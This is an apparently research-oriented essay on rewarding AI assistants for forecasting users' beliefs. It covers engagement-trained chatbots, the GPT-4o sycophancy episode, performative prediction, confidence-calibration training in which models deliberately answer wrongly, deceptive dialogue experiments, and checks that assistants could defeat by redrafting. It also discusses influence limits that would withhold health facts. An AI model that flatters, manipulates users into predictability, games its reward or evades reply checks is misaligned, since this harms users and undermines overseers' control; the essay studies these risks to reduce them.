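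A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the other party. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week of the 2024 presidential campaign, it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that the national average takes about three years to change by this much. The margins of error were wide, though, and the true effects could be close to zero. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, as Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent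 experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chatbot companies can use the same kind of signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues, describes how Chai Research did so for an app where people chat with artificial characters. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of engagement that users give without being asked, such as whether they continue the conversation. The company used it to reject the chatbot's low-scoring drafts, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did for political persuasion. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and the company kept over 30 per cent more of its users.

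The underlying model, GPT-J, had only 6 billion parameters and was weak even by 2023 standards, so the gain came from choosing well among mediocre replies. The paper measures how long people talked and whether they returned, but not whether the conversations did them any good or changed their beliefs. It is therefore evidence that selecting replies this way increases real users' engagement, but not that it harms them.

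The case that received most attention came two years later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

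The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

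OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem, and none of the evaluations it relied on for release measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were favourable. Similarly, in the simulated-user experiments, standard benchmarks did not detect the manipulation that training on approval had produced.

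Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the test scores looked good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and an optional early trial in which users could give feedback, but it did not promise to stop using ratings.

This is probably the best real example of approval training going wrong in a major assistant, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed. The episode was also short, because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice within days. A subtler change might have lasted longer.

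### How far the comparison with a belief forecast holds

A feed can only choose among existing posts, so it can't show a user the post that would change their mind if nobody has written it. Facebook's experience suggests that this limit is less strict than it sounds, since publishers and political parties learned which posts ranked highly and produced more of them. But that took months, and they were writing for a large audience. An assistant writes a new reply for one person, using what that person has just told it, and can produce a dozen drafts in seconds. In this respect, the effects of feeds are probably a low estimate of what an assistant could do with the same incentive.

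The other large difference is what the systems were trained to predict, which also makes the history harder to apply. YouTube predicted clicks, viewing time and satisfaction, and Facebook predicted interactions. No platform is known to have ranked posts by how far they would change a user's beliefs. Any effect feeds had on opinion was a by-product, so the null results from 2020 provide little evidence about a system that targets beliefs directly. The positive results don't show that such a system would be powerful either. Experiments on persuasive conversation are better evidence of how powerful it might be. A single discussion with an AI moved people's policy views several times as far as a week of altered posts on X moved their feelings about the other party.

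A company would also find it harder to optimise for belief than for engagement. A platform records every click automatically, but it has to ask people what they believe. YouTube's survey model reduces the need to ask, because a few people's answers can train it to predict everyone else's. Checking its predictions against answers held back from training is useful, but those answers concern videos that people had already watched. They can't show how well the model predicts reactions to material unlike anything the system has recommended before, which heavy optimisation would lead it to recommend.

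The way these measures failed is the part of this history that applies best to AI assistants. Clicks, viewing time and comments each tracked something people valued until a company ranked content by them. Surveys helped, but YouTube still had to judge truth separately, because satisfied viewers can be wrong. A reward based on forecasts of users' beliefs would have the same defect from the start, because it would not measure whether those beliefs were true.

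The history gives less reason to worry about using predictions to hold material back. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's removal of the angry reaction both did this, and neither change appears to have reduced engagement. Facebook's halved scores do show a risk in subtracting a penalty from a reward, because a correction of fixed strength makes little difference to the replies that gain the most reward from the penalised behaviour.

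## Why rewarding accurate forecasts can reward influence

A developer could reward an assistant for forecasting users' beliefs accurately instead of for changing them. This can still reward influence if the same model talks to the user and forecasts what the user will believe afterwards. The model can then become more accurate either by forecasting better or by making the user easier to forecast, even though the reward doesn't depend on which way the user's beliefs move.

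### An example with squared error

Suppose a user is wondering whether to move their savings into a high-risk fund, and the assistant forecasts the probability that they will change their mind by the end of the conversation. The outcome counts as 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and the developer scores the forecast by its squared error, (forecast − outcome)². If the true chance is q, the best forecast is q itself, and its expected error is

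q(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the expected error is 0.25. Better forecasting can't lower it, because the user is truly undecided. But the assistant also writes the replies, and if it uses them to push the chance up to 95 per cent and forecasts 0.95, the expected error falls to 0.0475. This removes about four-fifths of the error without any improvement in forecasting skill.

Pushing the chance down to 5 per cent would earn the same reward, so the incentive favours certainty rather than any particular belief. As with a reward for belief shift, a clear explanation earns no more than pressure that makes the user just as certain.

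When users rate their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, the lowest possible expected squared error is the variance of the final rating, given what the forecaster knows. An assistant could reduce that variance by bringing everyone to the same rating. If it knows where each user started, it could also keep them at that rating, for example by reassuring them or discouraging them from reading anything that might change their mind. A limit on the size of the belief shift would not catch this second strategy, because the shift would be close to zero.

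### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is performative if making it changes the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes it produces, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the outcomes its own forecasts produce.

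The forecast with the best expected score can differ from the one that matches the real chance of the event. Suppose, for illustration, that a biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and that each point above 50 in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, since 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 per cent has a lower expected error, 0.1833, even though it raises the real chance of heads to only 76.7 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than misstating the odds increases it.

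Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how general this conflict is in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast has been made. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. They also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that expresses less than complete certainty is almost never exactly honest.

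In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all honest, because each, once published, would be the true probability. But under their formula, the AI gets the lowest expected squared error by declaring a run certain, which makes a run 94.6 per cent likely. The expected error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent.

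For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the dishonesty as small as one likes, but the stakes under these rules vary enormously from one probability to another. No proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. This limit applies to a forecast that gives a probability for every point on a belief slider, because it has 101 outcomes.

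In these models, the influence comes from the forecast itself. An assistant could instead keep its forecast private and influence the user through its replies, and a better scoring rule would do little to prevent this. An honest forecast scores best whichever reply the assistant sends, but an assistant that forecasts honestly can still raise its score by choosing replies that make the user more predictable.

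### How a change of algorithm can reveal the incentive

Whether a system learns to act on such an incentive depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020) call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system learns as though it didn't. They built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which algorithms lead a system to act on the incentive.

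In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so the model can accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Training rewards only the current round's score, so the agent should learn to defect.

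Models trained the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then kept the task and the reward the same but added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often failed. A copy that happened to make its own future easier had a better score when the algorithm compared the copies, so the algorithm kept it and made more copies of it.

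Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed even without selection among copies, so that selection wasn't the only cause. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it was often cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles people will click. By design, showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in models with more than 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive.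 Today's belief forecasts may also be too weak for the incentive to matter much yet. In tests by Shen and colleagues, they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in belief shifts.

Companies also select among trained models. Suppose a company gave several versions of an assistant to different users and kept the version whose forecasts of users' beliefs were most accurate. The company could end up choosing the version that had made its users most predictable, even if it had never rewarded accuracy in training.

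### Evidence from language models

The closest evidence from language models comes from research that trains a model to answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is right. The model partly controls the outcome it is forecasting, because it can deliberately give a wrong answer and report zero confidence.

The table shows the expected reward on a question that the model has a 40 per cent chance of answering correctly, assuming it reports its confidence accurately.

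| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared error of the confidence | −0.24 | 0 |
| One point if correct, minus the squared error | 0.16 | 0 |
| One point if correct, minus twice the squared error | −0.08 | 0 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the reward in the middle row never favours a deliberate mistake. They also showed that a logarithmic score can favour one, even when correct answers earn a point. A model learned to exploit this in a toy problem, but they saw no such behaviour when they trained a language model on a real question-answering dataset.

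*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on real datasets, models rewarded only for the accuracy of their confidence learned to answer wrongly with confidence near zero. Some rewards that also counted correctness led models to do this selectively. The last row of the table shows why this can happen. When the error in confidence counts double, a deliberate mistake earns more reward than a real attempt on any question the model has less than a 50 per cent chance of getting right.

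Language models can learn to make their forecasts more accurate by deliberately giving wrong answers, though making a person predictable takes more skill than that. Wrong answers can be discouraged by also rewarding correct ones, which works because a right answer is plainly better than a wrong one. This remedy is harder to apply to beliefs, because on many questions people don't agree on what the user should believe. Rewarding the model for moving users towards a chosen belief would bring back the reward for persuasion.

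Two papers from October 2026 are closer to the case of a conversational assistant. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, trained assistants for tasks such as persuasion, emotional support and bargaining. At each turn the reward was

progress towards the target state − 0.25 × squared error in estimating the user's state

The user's state covers their beliefs, desires, intentions and mood. One frozen model provides the state treated as true, and a second model estimates it from the conversation. Liu and colleagues intended the error term to teach the assistant to understand the user. However, the second model stays fixed during each round of updates to the assistant, so the assistant can reduce the error in that round only through what it writes. It can draw out what the user thinks, or it can steer them into a state that is easier to estimate.

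The trained assistant persuaded 79 per cent of resistant simulated users to donate to charity, compared with 58 per cent for one trained only to imitate human dialogues. But training rewarded persuasion directly, and Liu and colleagues did not test the assistant without the error term, so we can't tell from their results whether that term made users more predictable.

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict users' responses without rewarding it for accuracy. The assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it expects the user to be dissatisfied. Training corrects the predictions against a simulated user's responses, but the reward depends only on how well the task went and how much effort it required of the user. The assistant is therefore not rewarded for choosing a draft whose effect is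 easy to predict. Its predictions still improved. On coding tasks, their word overlap with the actual responses scored 43.8 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for a version without the prediction training. However, each version was scored on its own conversations, so part of the difference could be due to the user responding more predictably to the trained version.

Nobody appears to have rewarded an assistant for forecasting real users' beliefs and then checked whether those users became more predictable. For conversational assistants, the effect has only been inferred from theory, small simulations and the experiments on models' own answers.

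### Removing the incentive and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a separate forecaster that only observes. Neither the user nor the assistant sees its forecasts, and its accuracy doesn't affect the assistant's reward. However, the developer has to run a second model, and the forecaster lacks any private knowledge the assistant has of its own behaviour. The forecasts also can't protect anyone during the conversation.

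If the developer uses the forecasts to block replies, the forecaster gains some influence over what the user reads. If it is scored only on the replies that get through, it could improve its score by forecasting large belief shifts for replies whose effects are hard to predict, so that the filter blocks them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. This removes their incentive to influence the decision, but the experiments so far cover only a toy environment.

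A developer who wants the assistant to make the forecasts could score them only on replies the assistant didn't choose. Another model could write the replies, or the system could pick at random among several drafts. The assistant then can't raise its score by choosing its words. But picking at random sometimes sends users a worse reply, and an assistant that learns to forecast the effects of another model's replies may be less accurate about its own.

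Another option is to train the forecaster on past conversations and then freeze it. Later conversations can't affect its training, but it becomes outdated as users and the assistant change. Its mistakes also go uncorrected, so an assistant trained against its forecasts can learn to exploit them. Freezing doesn't help if the assistant still earns reward for the forecaster's accuracy. In that case, as in the system Liu and colleagues built, the assistant can earn the reward only by changing the conversation.

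Retraining the forecaster periodically keeps it current. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each update treats the outcomes already observed as fixed, the forecaster converges to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of learning algorithms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns the same idea into a general requirement that the effects of a prediction never feed back as a training signal.

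Honest forecasts can still do harm. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10 per cent if it starts from a forecast of 55 per cent, but at 90 per cent if it starts from 65 per cent. In the second case the bank probably suffers a run, even though nobody rewarded the forecaster for causing one. Stable forecasts can also be less accurate than the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest error.

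A developer can also bring back the incentive to influence users by choosing between versions of an assistant according to how well each predicts its own users' beliefs. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any change a learner made went to another learner. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the unit tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

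## Using the forecast to restrain the assistant

A developer can use a forecast of influence to restrain an assistant, either by penalizing predicted influence in training or by checking replies before the assistant sends them. Both methods need a baseline, the state of mind from which the developer measures unwanted influence. A penalty with the wrong baseline can discourage honest corrections even if the forecast is accurate.

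### Penalising changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed plan for such a penalty. It proposes that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The company can't observe users' tastes directly, but it has records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user chose.

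The company first trains a model on these records. The model estimates a user's tastes at the next step from their history, then predicts their choice using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. Training corrects the model when the user chose something else. The company then runs the new recommender with the model in place of a user. The recommender offers items, the model simulates a choice, and both are added to the history for the next round. The company uses many such runs to forecast how tastes would change under the recommender before any real user has used it.

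To decide which movements are unwanted, the researchers compare them with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is natural drift, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that offers items at random. The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's tastes at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the tastes they would have had under the safe shift. Items and tastes are lists of numbers, and the product x · u measures how much a person with tastes u values item x. E means the average over simulated runs. If a user values gambling videos at 0.9 but would have valued them at 0.2 under the safe shift, each one they choose adds 0.7 to D. The formula counts only the tastes that the chosen items appeal to, so a recommender could make someone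 lose interest in cookery without adding to D, as long as it never offered them cookery videos.

In training, the reward for each chosen item was the sum of its values under the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes natural drift would have given them. Apart from scale, this equals engagement minus a third of each of the two distances.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users.

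| Recommender | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender was the most engaging, but its users would have found the recommended items worthless by their initial tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The penalised recommender's higher total score is weak evidence of success, because it was trained to maximise that score. But the researchers also plotted users' tastes, which stayed closer to natural drift with the penalty.

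A company would have to train its recommender on the forecaster's predictions instead of users' true tastes. This made little difference in the simulation, where the penalised recommender had a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table. The forecaster was much less accurate about the unpenalised recommender, predicting a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the one that manipulated users.

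The researchers built this environment to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world. The recommenders could make only six kinds of selection, whereas an assistant can write anything. Natural drift is also harder to define for an assistant, because a random reply isn't a sensible stand-in for having no assistant.

### Training a speaker not to mislead

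Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised false beliefs instead of change. In their experiments, one language model tries to achieve something by talking to another. The conversation concerns a short list of facts, and the researchers know which are true. A further model estimates the listener's belief in each fact before and after. Belief misalignment is then

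M = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / n

where n is the number of messages from the speaker. The distance adds up, over all the facts, the gap between the listener's belief and the correct value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A positive M means that the speaker left the listener further from the truth.

| Task | What the speaker wants | Something the speaker might hide |
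|---|---|---|
| House showing | A buyer to come and see a house | The neighbourhood isn't quiet |
| Nutrition | A patient to adopt healthier habits | Herbal teas don't boost energy |
| Charity | A donor to give up to $2 | Only 65 per cent of donations go directly to helping children |
| Deal or No Deal | A good share of some books, hats and balls | How much each item is worth to the speaker |

To test whether M matches what people mean by deception, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. M correlated with their ratings at 0.79. Three scores based on the speaker's individual statements had lower correlations, from 0.58 to 0.67, perhaps partly because they miss omissions. A charity worker who never mentions the overheads hasn't lied, but the donor may still get a false impression. A score that adds up all changes in belief, whether towards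 the truth or away from it, reached 0.74. With only 60 dialogues, the gap between 0.74 and 0.79 could easily be due to chance.

The models misled listeners in about 26 per cent of their turns, even when they weren't instructed to. Ordinary training to follow instructions reduced misalignment in some tasks and increased it in others. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, misalignment fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task but rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task, where lying helps to persuade the buyer to visit.

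The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
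| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning on belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception, but this doesn't mean that the seller told 77.6 per cent fewer lies. M can be negative, and the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means that the listener ends up as far from the truth as they began. A score of 0.49 would then be almost neutral, and 0.11 would mean that the seller moved the buyer most of the way to the truth. That is a large improvement, but the percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale.

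The seller's task reward also fell by about a quarter. Part of that drop is probably appropriate, because a seller who is honest about a small house on a noisy street should attract fewer visitors. But imitating filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so a developer might reasonably prefer it to the stronger method.

The experiment covered one task, and the trained model faced a simulated listener that mostly believed what it was told. The researchers note that M can overstate deception when a listener reads too much into a minor remark, and understate it when a sceptical listener does not change their mind.

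### How a truth can offset a lie

M sums the distance from the truth across facts, so a speaker can offset a lie about one fact with a true statement about another. Suppose a house has a garage, and its street is not quiet. The buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "the house has a garage" and "the street is quiet", so the total distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller sends one message.

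| What the seller tells the buyer | Beliefs afterwards | Distance from the truth | M | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about both | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| The truth about the garage, a lie about the street | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The seller who lies about the street scores 0, the same as a seller who stays silent. The honest seller scores higher, so training on M alone favours honesty. But if the reward also includes a bonus for getting the buyer to visit, the seller can lie about what matters most to this buyer and make up the lost score with true remarks about the garage, the basement and the kitchen.

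A developer could prevent this by counting, for each fact, only movement away from the truth. The honest seller would then score 0 and the other seller 0.4. But a seller who said nothing would also score 0, so this score gives the seller no reason to correct a false belief the buyer already had. A developer could use both scores and give more weight to the facts that the user's decision depends on.

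The last column of the table shows a more serious problem with simple penalties. Total movement is 0.8 in both cases, so a penalty on it punishes the honest seller as heavily as the one who lied. People's ratings still agreed quite well with total movement in the four tasks, perhaps because the speakers who changed listeners' beliefs the most were often the misleading ones. That pattern wouldn't hold for an assistant that mostly corrects mistakes.

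Facts can also depend on each other. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer wrongly concludes that it also has many bedrooms and goes to see it. A lie can also bring someone closer to the truth, as when a seller calls a small house big and the buyer correctly infers that it has plenty of bedrooms. The researchers left such connections out because human raters would have found them hard to judge. In a real conversation, the score would have to cover what the user is likely to infer as well as what the assistant states.

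### Choosing the baseline

A developer has at least four baselines to choose from. Suppose a user rates their belief that antibiotics will cure their cold at 80 out of 100. The assistant explains that colds are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't work on, and the user lowers the rating to 10. Without the conversation, the rating would have drifted to 75. The table compares this case with a question that has no agreed answer, such as whether the user should leave a steady job to start a business.

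| Baseline | Correction about antibiotics | Question with no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Penalises it by 70 points | Usable, but protects whatever the user already thinks |
| Natural drift | Penalises it by 65 points | Usable if someone can estimate the drift |
| The truth | Credits it with 70 points | Fails, because there is nothing to measure from |
| What the user would endorse | Accepts it, if the user would agree after checking | Usable in principle, but very hard to verify |

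Of the four, only the truth actively rewards the correction, but it is also the only one that fails completely when there is no agreed answer. In that case, a developer could use the company's own opinion about leaving steady jobs instead, but the penalty would then reward the assistant for moving users towards that opinion.

Natural drift avoids that choice, but nobody can observe what a user would have come to believe without the assistant. A company could compare users with a control group, but that would give only an average, not a figure for each user. The drift may not deserve much trust either. If the user would otherwise have spent the evening reading advertisements for business courses, their beliefs would have drifted toward what the advertisers wanted.

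Endorsement comes closest to what most people care about. Few of us object when a doctor changes our mind about antibiotics, because we would accept the explanation after looking into it. But using endorsement requires forecasting the user's considered judgement, which is harder than forecasting where they will put a slider. Asking the user afterwards isn't enough, because a successfully manipulated user may endorse the result. The eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared in 2024 all had problems of this kind.

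A sensible compromise is to treat matters of fact differently from the user's own decisions. When a user is considering starting a business, the developer can penalise the assistant for leaving them with a less accurate estimate of how many new businesses close within five years. Whether the risk is worth taking is up to the user, so on that question the developer can restrict how the assistant argues instead of what the user concludes. The assistant could still slant the decision by choosing which true figures to mention.

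### Checking a draft before sending it

A developer could also add a check just before the assistant sends a reply. The assistant writes a draft, and a separate forecaster estimates how much the draft would change the user's belief in each important claim. If every estimate is small, the system sends the draft. If any estimate is large, the system checks whether good evidence supports the claim, whether the user asked for an opinion, and whether the draft relies on pressure or leaves out something the user would want to know.

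If a large predicted shift comes from solid evidence, the assistant can send the draft, ideally with the evidence set out so that the user can check it. The assistant should revise a draft that relies on enthusiasm or urgency. In the earlier investing example, the forecaster predicted that the draft about a volatile fund would move the user by 18 points, so the system would have the assistant add the risk of loss and remove the excitement. Rewording can't make up for a hidden interest, so if the operator earns a commission on the fund, the reply should disclose that too.

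Zeng and colleagues' assistant already revises its drafts based on the user response it predicts, but it does this to avoid dissatisfying the user. An assistant that revises for that purpose could remove unwelcome facts.

Redrafting can defeat the check. Suppose that the limit is 10 points, that every draft would actually move the user by 15, and that the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each draft then has about a 30 per cent chance of passing. If the assistant can try five drafts and the errors are independent, it has about an 83 per cent chance of getting one through, and that reply still moves the user by 15 points. Errors on similar drafts would probably be similar, which lowers the figure, but extra attempts would still raise the chance of passing. The system should therefore allow few attempts and require each revision to fix a specific fault,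 not just lower the forecast.

A limit on single replies also misses gradual influence. Ten replies that each move a user by 4 points would all pass but could add up to a 40-point shift, so the check has to keep a running total for the conversation.

The check must also be able to block a reply. In Wei and colleagues' work, penalties reduced misleading arguments, but teaching the models to recognise fabrications hardly reduced them. An assistant that only notices a problem with its draft may therefore still send the draft.

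### What developers' rules say about manipulation

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

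The clearest rule on manipulation is one of OpenAI's "red lines", commitments that apply to every use of its models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", or for eroding participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red lines are unchanged.

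The passages he quotes from the new version apply even more directly to forecasts. OpenAI wants GPT to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", for example by pointing out that someone may regret sending an angry email. Much like the endorsement baseline, this requires predicting the user's considered judgement. But even if GPT predicts that the user would drop the email after some thought, OpenAI does not want it to act as though they had already chosen to. GPT may mention the possible regret, and the user still decides whether to send the email.

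So the Spec permits forecasting a user's reaction but restricts acting on that forecast in the user's place. These passages don't limit how far a user's beliefs may move. A check based only on the size of d̂ would wrongly flag a correction that moves someone by 70 points, which can comply with these passages, and wrongly pass a 2-point nudge that crosses a red line because it is part of a targeted manipulation campaign.

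Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A debating app could presumably request one-sided arguments, and a reply-time check would need to account for the user's choice.

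Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, emphasises character and virtue, according to Mowshowitz, while OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. HeCharacterises the difference as having, if anything, grown. A fixed procedure, such as disclosing any commercial interest before a recommendation, fits more easily into a set of rules. Under an approach based on character, the model would treat a forecast as one more piece of information when judging for itself whether its influence is fair. This gives it more freedom to make an honest correction that breaks a numerical limit, but also to excuse its own conduct.

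Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin notes. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against written rules for model behaviour. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79 per cent of the time on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. These models and rules are now out of date, so the audit is better evidence that compliance varies by rule than of how current models behave.

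### Withholding facts that would change a mind

A restraint on influence can also make an assistant withhold what a user most needs to know. Suppose someone with high blood pressure feels well and rates the statement "I can safely stop taking my tablets" at 80. The assistant drafts a clear answer: high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, stopping treatment can raise the risk of a stroke, and the user should talk to their doctor first. The forecast shift is −60. A limit of 10 points blocks this answer but allows a vague one that says everybody is different and a doctor may have advice, because its forecast shift is only −5.

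A penalty in training would teach the same habit. Under the earlier rule, reward equals helpfulness minus 0.1 times the size of d̂. If the clear answer scores 7 for helpfulness and the vague answer only 4, their rewards are 7 − 6 = 1 and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Training then favours vagueness, most strongly for the users who are most mistaken, because their beliefs have the furthest to move.

The problem gets worse as assistants get better. Imagine an assistant that manipulates users in 1 per cent of conversations, and a limit that blocks half of those conversations and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, the limit blocks 50 manipulative ones and 495 honest ones, so about nine in ten of the blocked conversations are honest. (The figures are invented, but any well-behaved assistant would produce a similar pattern unless the limit was very good at sparing honest replies.)

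OpenAI's rules have moved away from this kind of restraint. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (discussed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Taken literally, it would discourage the clear answer about the tablets. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the aim was to avoid "steering users with an agenda" while helping them make their own best decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The wording about agendas suits the patient with the tablets better, because it restricts the assistant's purpose rather than changes in the user's mind.

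An exemption for well-supported facts would solve most of the problem in medicine, where the check can compare a draft with clinical guidelines. The check shouldn't rely on the assistant's own opinion of its evidence, since an assistant under pressure to persuade would learn to call everything well supported. The exemption is much less useful for advice about a marriage or a career, where there are no guidelines, so the developer has to accept some wrongly blocked replies or some unwanted influence.

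Withholding information can also mislead the user. An assistant without a forecast may fail to mention the risk of a stroke simply because it overlooked the risk. But if the system withholds that fact because it predicted that the fact would correct the user's belief, the safeguard has caused a form of deception under the broader definitions, which include sustaining a false belief.

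## Using the forecast to monitor the assistant

A monitor doesn't withhold facts in this way because it doesn't block or change any reply. It is a separate system that reads the conversation and flags it if something looks wrong. With today's forecasts, most flags on single conversations would be mistaken, but a monitor could still detect a change in an assistant's average influence.

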